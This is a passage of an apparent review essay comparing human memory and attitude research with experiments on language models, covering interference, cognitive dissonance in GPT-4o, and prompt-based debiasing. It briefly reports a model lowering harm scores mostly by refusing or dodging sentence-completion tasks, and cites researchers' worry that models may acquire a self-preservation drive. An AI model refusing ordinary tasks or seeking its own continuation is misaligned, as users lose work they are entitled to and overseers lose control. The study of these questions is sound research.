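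None of these studies ran that test. The nearest evidence is about filler in general. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) hid a value among unrelated lines and asked models for it. When the value had never changed, GPT-4o and several models with about 70 billion weights answered every 320-line prompt correctly. Filler therefore did little harm by itself, but the study did not compare positions in a list, so it doesn't show how filler affects recency.

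Serial position passes the failure check for the general shape of the curve, and less clearly for details such as where recall begins. It fails the dependency check for rehearsal, and that check has not been done for the filled delay. Putting important material at the start or end may still help both readers and models, but we can't use studies of human memory to predict when it will stop working for a model.

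### Old values that block new ones

People who have moved house sometimes give their old address by mistake. Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which earlier learning gets in the way of later learning. In retroactive interference, later learning gets in the way of earlier learning.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested models on streams of updates such as "visual art: Pollock", followed later by "visual art: Basquiat". Updates for 46 categories were mixed together, and the model had to give the latest value for each category. As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell log-linearly, so each doubling lowered it by roughly the same number of percentage points. All but one of the mid-sized models fell from perfect accuracy to zero.

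To rule out length as the cause, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same size and varied only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two categories and below 5% with 46. Neither length nor the number of old values can explain that drop alone, because both stayed the same.

Guo and colleagues used a cleaner control, comparing prompts of equal length with and without old values of the same variable. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was nearly perfect without old values and got worse as they accumulated. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. In a related test using dialogues about people's preferences, when the model gave an old value, a simple statistical method could still read the current value from the model's internal activity, assigning the current value an average probability of 85%.

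The errors seem to come from how the model selects among values. Guo and colleagues analyse a one-layer network in which the chance of copying a value equals its share of attention. Suppose the network attends only to the current and old values, and the current value's attention score is 2 higher than each old one's. The current value's share is then e² / (e² + k), where k is the number of old values. It is 88% with one old value, 51% with seven and just over 10% with 63. Across this range, each doubling of k lowers the share by about 8 to 17 percentage points, so even this simple network comes fairly close to the log-linear decline.

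Guo and colleagues then manipulated the proposed cause by raising the attention scores of the current value and lowering those of the old ones as the model answered. This increased the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 42% to 89% without making any correct answer wrong. A milder, fixed adjustment barely helped Qwen2.5-14B. The method is a good test of the cause but a limited remedy, because a separate program must first identify the current value.

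According to one long-standing theory of interference, human memories also compete when they share a cue. Guo and colleagues took 120 prompts that Qwen had failed and renamed the variable in the earlier entries. The same values stayed in the same places but no longer belonged to the variable in question, and Qwen could then answer correctly. The dependency, described as competition for a shared cue, is therefore present in models, and changing it changes the effect. It would be reasonable to try advice based on this, such as giving different versions of a document clearly different names.

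The resemblance is weaker in other respects. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) tested 39 models on the same kind of stream, asking for either the first value in each category or the latest. With 300 values per category, average accuracy was about 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Every model recalled first values better than latest ones on a score that combined all the list lengths. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments, where new learning disrupts memory of old material more than the reverse, though this depends on the procedure.

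The direction of the difference is probably more reliable than the exact scores. Five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have an identical score of 162.5 for recalling first values, which would be unlikely if the score measured fine differences between them. The studies also disagree about which old values models wrongly recall. Chattaraj and Raj found that when there were few updates, the errors came mostly from the beginning of the stream, whereas Guo and colleagues found that models favoured the most recent old value.

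### Telling a person or a model to forget

Interference in people tends to level off. Wang and Sun cite a 2009 study by Klaus Oberauer and Katrin Vockenberg in which, after a certain point, more updates did little further harm, apparently because people detach an old value from its cue before storing the new one. In the formula above, this keeps k small. People can also discard old information on request, which psychologists call directed forgetting. Sara Festini and Patricia Reuter-Lorenz reported in 2014 that telling people to forget items they were holding in mind reduced interference from those items.

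Wang and Sun tried the same instruction on models, inserting sentences such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" near the end of the stream. At 100 updates per category, this improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and made GPT-4.1 mini worse. Many of the remaining errors were values that came just before the instruction, so it seems to have drawn attention to the material it was supposed to remove. Asking models to work out where the answer would be didn't help. They correctly said it was at the end but then failed to retrieve it.

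Wang and Sun got better results by interrupting the stream of updates with a made-up question about the current values and a made-up answer, then presenting the remaining updates as a new request. With this interruption, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 updates per category as it had with 30 to 45 without it. The reset was only partial. About 120 updates followed the interruption, so a full reset would have made the task about as easy as one with two or three updates per category. Wang and Sun compare the effect to the way people close off outdated information. A simpler explanation may be that post-training on conversations had taught the model to concentrate on the latest request.

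Wang and Sun tested no people, so the comparison with people is indirect. The human studies they cite used different tasks, and it is hard to believe that anyone could hear 18,400 updates and then give the latest value of all 46 categories. More importantly, a person told to forget something can stop rehearsing it, but telling a model to forget only adds a sentence to a context that still contains every old value.

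Other wording can help a model. When a dialogue repeated an old preference shortly before the question, Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value at least 75% of the time. That may be partly reasonable, since someone who mentions an old preference again might have gone back to it. When the dialogue explicitly marked the repeated preference as out of date, the rate fell to about 25%. A label on the misleading statement may be easier for a model to use than an instruction to disregard everything before a certain point, but no experiment compared the two on the same task.

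Researchers are still looking for a more general remedy. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* tested advanced models on 2,000 conversations and found that they struggled to disregard some information while keeping the rest. *Learning to Forget* (2026) proposes a remedy for proactive interference inspired by the way sleep consolidates memories, though if the remedy works, that won't show that models need sleep.

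### The fan effect

The fan effect also involves competition for a shared cue. In John Anderson's 1974 study, people learned sentences such as "The doctor is in the park" and then judged whether they had seen particular pairings of a person and a place. They took longer if they had learned more facts about that person or place, whether or not they had seen the pairing.

Roberts and colleagues varied the number of facts directly, whereas most research on position in models has varied only where an answer appears. They gave models a list of 26 people and places in which each person and each place appeared up to three times, asked whether a given person was in a given place, and measured the probability of the answers "present" and "absent". When the model Mistral correctly answered "absent", its confidence fell as the number of facts about the person or the place rose. For another model, SOLAR,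 more facts about the person lowered confidence but more facts about the place raised it.

Neither model showed a significant fan effect when the pairing was present. Roberts and colleagues explain that finding a pairing in the context makes its presence nearly certain, but failing to find one leaves open the possibility that the model overlooked it. They first proposed this explanation after a surprising result in an earlier experiment with lists of birds, furniture and other categories, then used it to predict the result for people and places.

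The result only partly supports this explanation. Present and absent pairings differ in more than certainty, and a better test would keep the question the same while making the list harder to search. Roberts and colleagues used only the two of six models that had shown a clear effect in the earlier experiment. They also excluded low-probability answers, using cut-offs they chose after looking at the data. People show the effect for both kinds of pairing, so the failure check passes only for absent ones. This difference is probably because a person has to retrieve the list from memory, whereas the model still has it in its context.

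### How models perform in 2026

The best models now handle simple updates well. With 256 old values of one variable, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts even when it reasoned briefly first, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. Wang and Sun had found in 2025 that reasoning usually didn't help, so whether it helps seems to depend on the model and the load. The models that Chattaraj and Raj tested also varied widely. On their combined score, out of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 got 178 for first values and 170 for latest ones. GPT-5 got 186 and 99, and the older reasoning model o1 got 186 and 22.

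More complicated histories still cause errors. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels or software builds among 16 slots, then asked models what a given slot now contained. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and ran out of space on nine others. When Guo and colleagues replaced the history with a snapshot of the final state, both models answered all 40 correctly. Working from the history requires much more than ignoring old values, because each operation depends on the results of earlier ones, and few people could do it without pencil and paper. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

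## Changing one's opinion after writing an essay against it

Earlier text can change the opinions a model gives as well as the facts it reports. After GPT-4o writes an essay praising a politician, it rates that politician more highly. People also tend to move towards a position after arguing for it. Psychologists usually explain this with cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's 1957 theory that people feel discomfort when their thoughts or actions contradict each other and look for ways to relieve it. A student who opposes higher tuition fees but has just argued for them can't undo the argument, but can ease the discomfort by deciding that higher fees might not be so bad.

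The resemblance has led to a dispute about whether GPT-4o has something like a human sense of self. The first of the six steps is hard to apply here, because psychologists are no longer sure that people behave as the textbooks describe.

### What the human effect is supposed to depend on

In 1959 Festinger and a colleague had people do a boring task and then tell the next participant that it was enjoyable, for either a small or a large payment. Those who got the small payment changed their opinion of the task more. According to Festinger's theory, a large payment is a good enough reason for the lie, while a small one leaves the contradiction unresolved.

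Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of payment. In the usual procedure, called induced compliance, researchers tell some people that they are free to refuse before they write against their own opinion, and instruct others to write. Being instructed gives people an excuse for writing the essay, so those who feel free to refuse should change their opinion more. Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found this in 1983 with students who opposed an alcohol ban on campus and wrote in favour of one. The effect was very large, at 2.4 standard deviations, but each group had only ten students.

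The main theories disagree about what causes the change. In Festinger's theory, the cause is discomfort. People who can blame their discomfort on something else, such as a pill, should therefore change their opinion less, and researchers reported this result in 1974. Elliot Aronson thought that contradictions matter only when they threaten people's view of themselves as moral and competent. Claude Steele proposed that the threat is to a person's integrity more generally. If so, people who first affirm a value they care about should have less need to change their opinion, and Steele and a colleague reported this result in 1983.

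Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains the change without appealing to discomfort. Bem argued that people work out their own opinions partly as an outsider would, by looking at what they have done. Someone who argued for higher fees without pressure would infer that they probably don't mind the increase much. Choice matters in this theory too, because behaviour under orders is weak evidence of a person's opinions.

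Another, simpler explanation is self-persuasion. People who have to think of arguments for a position may find some of them convincing. This explanation doesn't require discomfort, a view of oneself or a feeling of choice.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues tried the procedure on GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025). In each of the 150 conversations in their first study, the model wrote an essay in favour of Vladimir Putin, an essay against him, or an unrelated one about the normal distribution. The prompts said that it could choose which kind to write but that one kind would be more useful. The model then rated Putin on four seven-point scales, including his overall leadership and his effect on the economy. The researchers introduced the ratings as an unrelated task and told the model, "Please do not base your answers on the prior task".

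They asked each of the four questions in a separate branch of the conversation, so one rating could not influence the next. Because ChatGPT's ratings also varied between days and accounts, they collected one conversation of each kind together, on the same day and in the same account.

The instruction to ignore the essay did not prevent a large shift. A positive essay raised the ratings by 2.16 standard deviations and a negative one lowered them by 1.80, compared with the unrelated essay. Telling models to forget old values had similarly little effect in Wang and Sun's experiments.

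Lehr and colleagues recognised that this could happen without any human-like psychology. Text that praises someone usually goes on to praise them more, so the essay itself could influence the ratings. They predicted that this influence would be the same whether or not the model had supposedly chosen the essay. To test this, they ran a second study of 900 conversations, giving the model a nominal choice in half of them and an order in the other half.

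Choice did make a difference. The positive essay raised the ratings by 2.01 standard deviations after an order and by 2.75 after a choice. The negative essay lowered them by 1.37 after an order and by 1.83 after a choice. The evidence is weaker for the negative essays, because choice and an order differed by only 0.25 standard deviations when compared directly, and the difference was not significant when the researchers used the numerical ratings alone. They explain that choice made all the ratings slightly more positive, which hid part of its effect on the negative essays.

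Most of the shift did not depend on giving the model a choice. For both kinds of essay, when the model was ordered to write, its average rating moved about three quarters as far from its control as when it was given a choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that the influence of earlier text may explain this part of the shift.

To test whether the model simply wrote better essays when it had a choice, the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity. Controlling for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice. This control is useful, but it does not account for the wording of the request, which stays in the context window. A request that offers a choice differs from an order in tone and content, and either difference could affect the model's later ratings of Putin.

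Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of the human sense of self. They argue that choice can matter only if there is someone who chooses, at least as a point of reference. They do not claim that the model is conscious or feels dissonance, and they think it most likely mimics people. They also worry that models could pick up undesirable human traits, such as aggression or a drive for self-preservation, in the same way.

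In the first study, average ratings moved almost equally far in both directions after essays for and against Putin. This fits the influence of earlier text better than dissonance, because a model that simply follows the tone of what comes before would be expected to shift this way. An essay should cause dissonance only if it conflicts with what the writer thinks, so opposing essays can both do so only if the writer's view lies somewhere between them. This is possible, since Lehr and colleagues did expect GPT-4o to be fairly centrist.

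### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, tested whether GPT-4o had to write the essay itself for its ratings to change. They repeated the first study, but the model wrote the essay in only some conversations. In the others, the user's message already contained one. They ran both conditions in the chat interface, through the API, and with the whole exchange inside a single message that labelled each part as the user's or the model's. In all three formats, the ratings shifted toward the essay's position, whoever had written it.

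This is a good test of a dependency. A person should feel little dissonance about an essay that someone else wrote, so a shift after such an essay needs another explanation. However, a shift in both conditions doesn't prove that authorship makes no difference. Reading someone else's essay can change people's minds, and writing one could still change them more, so the sizes of the two shifts have to be compared. Cummins and colleagues also repeated only the first study, so they did not test the effect of choice, which was the main evidence for a sense of self.

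Their other argument is less convincing. They object that the influence of the context window can't be a rival explanation, because a model's context can explain everything it does in a conversation. That is true in the same way that a person's brain can explain everything they do, but it leaves open which part of the context matters and whether the model treats a choice differently from an order.

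They do have a good reply to the finding about choice, which is that small changes in wording or formatting can greatly change a model's output for reasons unrelated to a self. Lehr and colleagues would need to show that the effect of choice differs from the effects of such changes.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al.*, deny that they treated the model as human and say that new data invalidate their critics' evidence. To settle the matter, an experiment should vary both authorship and choice. Neither the original studies, which varied choice, nor Cummins and colleagues, who varied authorship, did this. If having a choice increases the shift only when the model wrote the essay, dissonance becomes more plausible. If the same words about choice also increase the shift when the user supplied the essay, the wording is probably responsible.

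*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little sign that models treat their own writing differently on another task. Models wrote drafts and then decided whether to accept a correction known to be good. A writer with a flattering view of itself might resist such corrections more than an outsider would. In a trial with 27 drafts, models accepted 84% of the corrections whether or not they had written the draft, though a trial that small could have missed a real difference of up to about 14 percentage points. A larger trial with four models found small differences in both directions.

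### Whether people do it

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test so far of the effect in humans. Researchers in 39 laboratories across 19 countries recruited 4,898 students and included 3,822 of them in the main analysis. In nearly all the laboratories, the students heard that their university was considering a large rise in tuition fees, and two groups had up to five minutes to write arguments for it. An experimenter reminded one of these groups that taking part was voluntary, asked for their agreement and had them sign a form. The other group was simply told to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the university to look into.

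| Average answer | Argued for the policy, free to refuse | Argued for the policy, instructed | Wrote on other topics, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since an earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
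| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Students who had argued for the policy supported it 0.26 standard deviations more than those who had written about other topics. The freedom to refuse made no difference to their opinions, though it clearly made them feel freer. The result was the same when the researchers left out students who had not followed the instructions, and the effects did not differ significantly between laboratories.

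The third group also became more favourable, by about half a point, although its members had not argued for the policy. This is possibly because support in the earlier survey averaged only about 1.6 on a scale that starts at 1, so random changes in people's answers would mostly be upwards. Without this group as a comparison, the effect of writing would have looked twice as large.

The findings on discomfort are mixed. Students felt more uncomfortable and conflicted when they argued for the policy, as Festinger, but not Bem, would have expected. But those who reported more discomfort supported the policy less afterwards. Vaidis and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to test the role of feelings. People who changed their minds may also have remembered the writing as less unpleasant.

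In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Willem Sleegers, who helped lead the project, says that the effect of writing tends to support the theory's core hypothesis. But the effect is just as compatible with self-persuasion. No group read arguments that someone else had written, so the study can't show whether students had to write the arguments themselves for their opinions to change. Cummins and colleagues asked the same question about GPT-4o.

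### The dispute about perceived choice

Eddie Harmon-Jones, who also worked on the GPT-4o study, and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the students who received an instruction still felt fairly free, with an average rating close to the middle of the scale. If even moderate freedom is enough to cause dissonance, both groups would have changed their opinions. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that people in nine earlier studies felt even freer after an instruction, and psychologists still counted those results as support for the theory.

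*From the illusion of choice to actual control* (Pauer, Linne and Erb, 2024) reanalysed the data by how free the students said they had felt, instead of by their group. Choice did seem to matter in this analysis, because among students who had argued for the policy, only those who reported a high degree of freedom moved towards it.

This is a correlation, and Sleegers and colleagues point out that strong opinions could produce it. Suppose half the students hate the idea of higher fees and the other half only mildly dislike it. Those who hate it may feel pushed into writing the essay and keep their opinion, while the others feel free and change theirs a little. Feeling free would then predict the change in opinion without causing it. The reanalysis was also exploratory, and it found the opposite relation among students who had written about other topics, which dissonance theory doesn't obviously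 explain.

The original experiment can be used to check this because students were randomly assigned to be told that they could refuse. Being told this raised their feeling of freedom by about two points. If that feeling changes opinions, the two groups' opinions should have differed afterward. Even on the measure that allows for the largest effect, the data suggest that each extra point of freedom raised support by at most about 0.1 points on the nine-point scale. This estimate assumes that every extra point has the same effect. If people only need to feel slightly free for their opinions to change, most of the students may already have felt free enough, and the objection about moderate freedom still stands. An experiment with a more forceful order could test that, if an ethics committee allowed it.

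The older evidence for an effect of choice is weaker than its quantity suggests. Sleegers and colleagues list about a hundred earlier experiments, none of them preregistered, meaning that no researcher had publicly fixed the plan of analysis in advance. Most had fewer than 25 people in each group. With 20 people in each of two groups, a difference d (measured in standard deviations) is normally significant only if

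d > 2.02 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.64

If the true effect were 0.2, any study of that size that found a significant effect in the right direction would have estimated it at three or more times its true size. If journals mostly published significant results, a large literature could have grown from a small effect or from none. The replication had well over a thousand people in each of its two groups, enough for a difference of less than 0.1 to be significant.

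The human finding contains two claims that have to be considered separately before anyone applies them to a model. The claim that people move towards a position after arguing for it passes the replication step, with a small effect, but the claim that they move further when they feel free to refuse currently does not.

### Closer to the textbook than to people

GPT-4o responded to choice in line with the textbook account of people, but the students in the replication did not. If the model and the students shared a mechanism, we would expect choice to affect both or neither. The model's match with the textbook account is therefore a reason to suspect imitation, in addition to the general point that imitation makes any match weaker evidence of a shared mechanism.

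The model may have copied a description of human behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. If people don't respond to choice in this way, their ordinary writing is unlikely to teach a model to do so. But the training text very probably includes textbooks and papers that describe the effect as established, and Lehr and colleagues based their prompts on the wording of experiments on it. Novels might also be a source, since characters often defend what they have freely chosen.

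This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that a model uses such descriptions when a conversation doesn't mention psychology. One could test it by training small models on texts that describe the opposite finding, in which people change their opinions more when they are ordered to write the essay than when they choose to. If the models' ratings then changed more after orders, the descriptions would be responsible. An easier test would offer the choice in words that psychologists never use.

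The replication also weakens the argument that the effect of choice on GPT-4o is a sign of something like a sense of self. That argument assumes that choice matters in people because they have a self. If choice doesn't reliably matter in people, who presumably do have selves, its effect on a model can't be a good test for a self. Lehr and colleagues point out that researchers have found related effects in monkeys and rats. This too suggests different causes, because a language model may well have learned the pattern from written language, which a monkey can't have done.

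The size of GPT-4o's shift also doesn't show that it is more susceptible than people. Lehr and colleagues note that their effects are far larger than those in human studies, but an effect size is the difference between groups divided by the spread of the answers. Different people give very different answers, while repeated runs of one model may be more like asking one person repeatedly. In the replication, students who argued for the policy by choice differed by 0.46 points from those who wrote on other topics. With a typical spread of about 1.8 points, that is 0.26 standard deviations. If the spread had been only 0.2 points, the same difference would have been 2.3 standard deviations, about as large as GPT-4o's.

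### Separating dissonance from the influence of earlier text

Besides authorship, an investigator could change several parts of the experiment to find out what causes the shift in a model.

| Change to the experiment | If something like dissonance causes the shift | If earlier text causes the shift |
|---|---|---|
| The user supplies the same essay | It becomes much smaller | It stays about the same |
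| The essay agrees with the model's existing view | There is little or none | The ratings still follow the essay |
| The model first writes about a value it supports | It becomes smaller | It changes no more than after other text of the same length |
| The investigator deletes the essay but leaves a note that the model chose to write it | Much of it remains | Most of it disappears |

The last change is the most informative because it separates the essay's content from the fact of having written it. A person who remembers volunteering to defend higher fees can feel inconsistent without a copy of the essay. The note would also be earlier text, so the investigator should compare it with one saying that somebody else wrote the essay.

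If the investigator deletes everything from the context, neither explanation predicts a shift, because the model stores nothing about the essay anywhere else. Its "attitude change" therefore lasts only while the text remains in the context. A change in a person's opinion is stored in the person, but Vaidis and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the writing, so their results can't show how long the change lasted.

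*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) included a version of self-affirmation, but it tested theories about people, not the behaviour of an ordinary chatbot. Gemma 2, an open model from Google, played participants in three classic experiments. In one, the characters told the next participant that a boring task was fun. In another, they expected to have to eat a worm. The researchers turned the theories of Festinger, Aronson and Bem into series of questions that the model answered before each character acted.

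The Festinger character, for example, first summarised its situation and listed its relevant attitudes and beliefs. It then looked for contradictions among its attitudes, beliefs and behaviour. If it found an important one, the program recorded that the character felt discomfort. The character then thought of three ways to resolve the contradiction and picked the most plausible. The result went into its memory as a thought and could influence what it did next. The Aronson character considered only contradictions that threatened its view of itself as moral or competent. The Bem character skipped the search for contradictions and asked itself three questions about its own behaviour.

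All three characters changed their attitudes much as people had in the original studies and reproduced the published results on self-affirmation. A character without any of these scripts did not change its attitude in any experiment. This seems to conflict with the results on GPT-4o, but the model, the tasks and the role-playing all differed. A short lie about a boring task also leaves much less one-sided text in the context than a whole essay does.

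The scripted characters aren't evidence that a language model has dissonance of its own, because the researchers wrote the mechanism into the instructions. They also adjusted the simulations by hand until the classic results appeared reliably. In early versions, all the characters waited in the same café before the experiment, which caused unintended dissonance in those whose personalities didn't suit a public place. The study is more useful as an example of the many-to-one problem, since three different mechanisms produced the same behaviour.

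*Confident but Conflicted* (Lerman, 2026) uses the word "dissonance" in a different sense, in a study of persuasion. It tested how four models responded when outside evidence contradicted their answers on 12 claims about health, not whether a model adjusts its views to fit its own actions. The models differed greatly in how easily they changed their answers, but almost none of the evidence moved any of them towards clearly false claims. This suggests a further check on the essay effect. If earlier text is responsible, an essay may have much less influence on a question with a settled answer than on whether a politician is a good leader.

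Anyone who has asked a chatbot for a one-sided essay and now wants a balanced opinion can already avoid this problem by starting a new conversation. Telling it to disregard the essay may not be enough, since GPT-4o's opinion still shifted by about two standard deviations even when it was told to do so.

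## Human techniques for correcting bias, used on language models

Psychologists, teachers and philosophers have developed many techniques to help people think more fairly. Most consist of questions or instructions, so anyone can put them in a prompt. One simple example, telling GPT-4o to disregard its own essay, did not work well. A more elaborate technique might do better, but the failure check and the dependency check still apply.

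### Formats for arguments

In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed separating an argument's claim from the evidence for it and from the warrant, the reasoning that links the two. "The street is wet, so it rained last night" has a claim and evidence but leaves out the warrant, that a wet street usually means rain. Writing the warrant down makes it easier to think of an exception, such as a street wet from cleaning.

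Toulmin's format should help a model only if the model confuses evidence with warrants. *Human writing structures transfer to LLMs because failure modes overlap* asserts that models do this, and that they skip qualifications when an argument feels strong, but it offers no test of the format. An investigator could give a model arguments with true evidence and a false warrant, and count how often it identifies the false warrant. Half the prompts would use Toulmin's headings, and half would use the same number of generic ones, such as "Part 1". If both kinds of heading worked equally well, any benefit would come from the added structure or room to write, not from separating evidence from warrants.

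Other conventions have nothing to do with how the author reasons. Scientists write a methods section so that other people can repeat their work, and the note suggests that this may matter less for models. That probably depends on the reader. A statistician checking a model's analysis of hospital data needs to know what the model did, however it reasons. The section has little use if nobody will ever repeat the analysis, even if the model has the same reasoning faults as people.

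### Five techniques against prejudice

*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapts five techniques for language models. Patricia Devine and colleagues had combined these techniques in a 2012 training programme that treats prejudice as a habit people can break with practice.

| Technique | Why it should help people | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype replacement | People can stop a stereotype that comes to mind and choose a fairer belief | Identify the stereotype, explain what is wrong with it and write a fairer alternative |
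| Counter-stereotypical imaging | Thinking of someone who doesn't fit a stereotype weakens the association | Identify the stereotype, describe a person who contradicts it and add details |
| Individuation | Facts about a person draw attention away from the person's group | Focus on the individual, look for specific facts and adjust the judgement |
| Perspective taking | Imagining another person's viewpoint makes stereotypes come to mind less easily | Take the viewpoint of the person, describe their likely feelings and use this in the answer |
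| Positive contact | Good experiences with a group increase knowledge and empathy and reduce anxiety | "Recall" a good experience with a member of the group and use it to challenge the stereotype |

The evidence that the programme works in people is mixed. In 2017 Patrick Forscher, Devine and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 292 people. The training made people more concerned about discrimination. But implicit bias, meaning automatic associations that people may not endorse, fell both in the group that had the training and in the group that did not.

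Raj and colleagues tried the techniques on three open models in three ways. They described a technique in the prompt, trained the model on 500 worked examples, or had the model answer first and then revise its answer using the technique.

Revision worked best. One of the five main tests, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a similar one, and an unbiased model should score 50%. Revision changed Llama 3.1 8B's score from 65.2% to 45.8%, slightly past the 50% target. Training followed by revision brought it to 49.1%, but training alone left it at 64.2%. On WinoBias, which tests whether a model assumes that people have stereotypical jobs for their gender, revision reduced the gap from 27.7 to 12.0 points. The models mostly kept their accuracy on general reasoning tests. Training on examples about gender also reduced other kinds of bias, by up to 14.8%.

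The results were worse when Llama 3.1 8B had to write freely. In a test with 50 unfinished sentences, describing the techniques in the prompt lowered a harm score from 0.96 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 6. But a score for refusing or dodging the task rose from 0.10 to 1.90 out of 2, so the model mostly avoided saying anything harmful by not completing the sentences. Training followed by revision had the same problem. Revision alone led to fewer refusals, but it lowered the harm score only to 0.76.

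In a second writing test, the model continued sentences such as "The gay person was regarded as". Revision did not significantly reduce the share of negative continuations overall. For sentences about people's jobs, revision increased this share from 0.5% to 7.5%.

Even a perfect bias score can be misleading. When the prompt included a worked example, all three models scored exactly zero for bias on BBQ, a set of questions about people in everyday situations. A model would also score zero if it always answered that there was not enough information, even when there was. The title of Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, applies to such scores.

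Revision reduced bias on several tests, but probably not for the reasons in the middle column of the table. The five techniques are supposed to work in different ways, yet they worked about equally well on Llama 3.1 8B. Raj and colleagues attribute the improvement to the psychological approach as a whole. But the revision prompts also shared simpler features, including a warning that the text might contain stereotypes, a second attempt for the model and a final order to remove bias.

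Positive contact is the clearest case of a technique that works on the model without the conditions it depends on in people. The model has never had a colleague, so the training examples contain invented memories, such as one of a non-binary colleague who led a project well. These memories can't teach the model anything new about real people, and nothing suggests that the model was anxious about meeting them. Positive contact was still one of the two most effective techniques, so it probably works on the model for a different reason than it does on people.

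Raj and colleagues also tested Self-Debias, an earlier prompting method that doesn't use the five techniques. On Llama 3.1 8B, Self-Debias came within 3.3 points of the ideal score on CrowS-Pairs, while revision came within 4.2 points. Revision did better than Self-Debias on WinoBias in all three models, so the psychological steps may still help on some tasks. Raj and colleagues don't claim that models reduce bias in the way people do.

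### "Could you be wrong?"

People often make better judgements after thinking about why they might be mistaken. In a 2009 study by Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig, people estimated an answer, considered how the estimate could be wrong, and then estimated again. Combining the two estimates improved accuracy about ten times as much as when people simply guessed again.

Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, put this question to ChatGPT-4o after it had answered three kinds of prompt:

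- **Word associations.** The model had to assign the name Sara or John to each of 14 words. It gave all seven words about home and family to Sara and all seven about work to John. When asked if it could be wrong, it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes.
- **A fictional disease.** The model chose an answer to a medical question about the Glianorex, an organ that researchers had made up. After the follow-up question, it noted that the disease appeared to be fictional.
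- **A doubtful finding.** The model described the "too much choice" effect, in which people with more options are less likely to choose or less satisfied with their choice. It didn't mention that a review of 50 experiments had found an average effect of almost zero. After the follow-up question, it brought up failed replications.

Hills ran each case more than ten times with similar results, and found much the same with three other models.

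The human explanation fits these cases fairly well. People know things they don't use until something reminds them, and the model evidently had relevant knowledge that its first answer left out. Hills adds that a model has to write an answer before it can evaluate it. If this explanation is right, the question should help when the training text contained the missing information and do little otherwise.

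However, Hills did not compare the question with any other follow-up. "Tell me more" might also have led the model to mention the failed replications. In the word task, the original prompt had allowed no explanation, so the follow-up gave the model its first chance to comment on its answers.

Hills also didn't test the question on correct answers, so a model that always says "Yes, I could be wrong" would look impressive in all three cases. The question could even make a model less accurate while correcting most of its mistakes. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. If the follow-up leads it to correct 18 of its 20 mistakes but also to replace 24 of its 80 right answers with wrong ones, it ends up with 74 right answers.

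### Anchoring

When people estimate a number, they tend to stay too close to any number they have just seen, a bias called anchoring. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) describes a test in which a model decides how much of something to allocate. One version asks only for the amount, and the other first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. The model shows anchoring if it chooses a higher amount in the second version.

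A common remedy for anchoring in people is to consider the opposite, by looking for reasons why the first number they saw might be wrong. According to one explanation, the number brings to mind facts that fit it, and looking for reasons against it helps people think of other facts too.

Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun reported in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) that having a model reason step by step, reflect on its answer or ignore the anchor was not enough to correct the bias. Collecting hints from many angles, so that no single piece of information dominated, did help. This is somewhat like considering the opposite, but the new information comes from outside the model, whereas a person has to find it in memory.

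Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested debiasing prompts on four groups of biases in GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The prompts worked well against the models' tendency to pick the first option. Without the prompts, the models picked it 77 to 79% of the time, when chance would give about 37%. The prompts improved a measure of independence from option position by 40.5% and accuracy on questions about social stereotypes by 5.9%. But they lowered accuracy by 4.4% on judgement questions, the group that includes anchoring.

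Anchoring itself may not have got worse, because the group also covers three other biases, such as continuing with a project because of money already spent. Accuracy here meant giving the same answer as when the question contained nothing to trigger the bias, so a prompt that made the models overcorrect would also have lowered accuracy. Perhaps position bias is easier to fix because a model can ignore the order of the options, whereas a model that ignores an anchor still has to work out which number to give.

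Considering the opposite may have a further problem in models, because a model that argues against an anchor of 74% adds more text about 74% to its context. Telling models to forget old values similarly seemed to draw attention to those values. An investigator could test this by comparing arguments against the anchor with equally long arguments about something else. Users can avoid the problem by starting a new conversation without the number, as they can with one-sided essays.

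### Where the biases come from

A remedy has to reach the cause of a bias, so it is useful to know which stage of training produces it.

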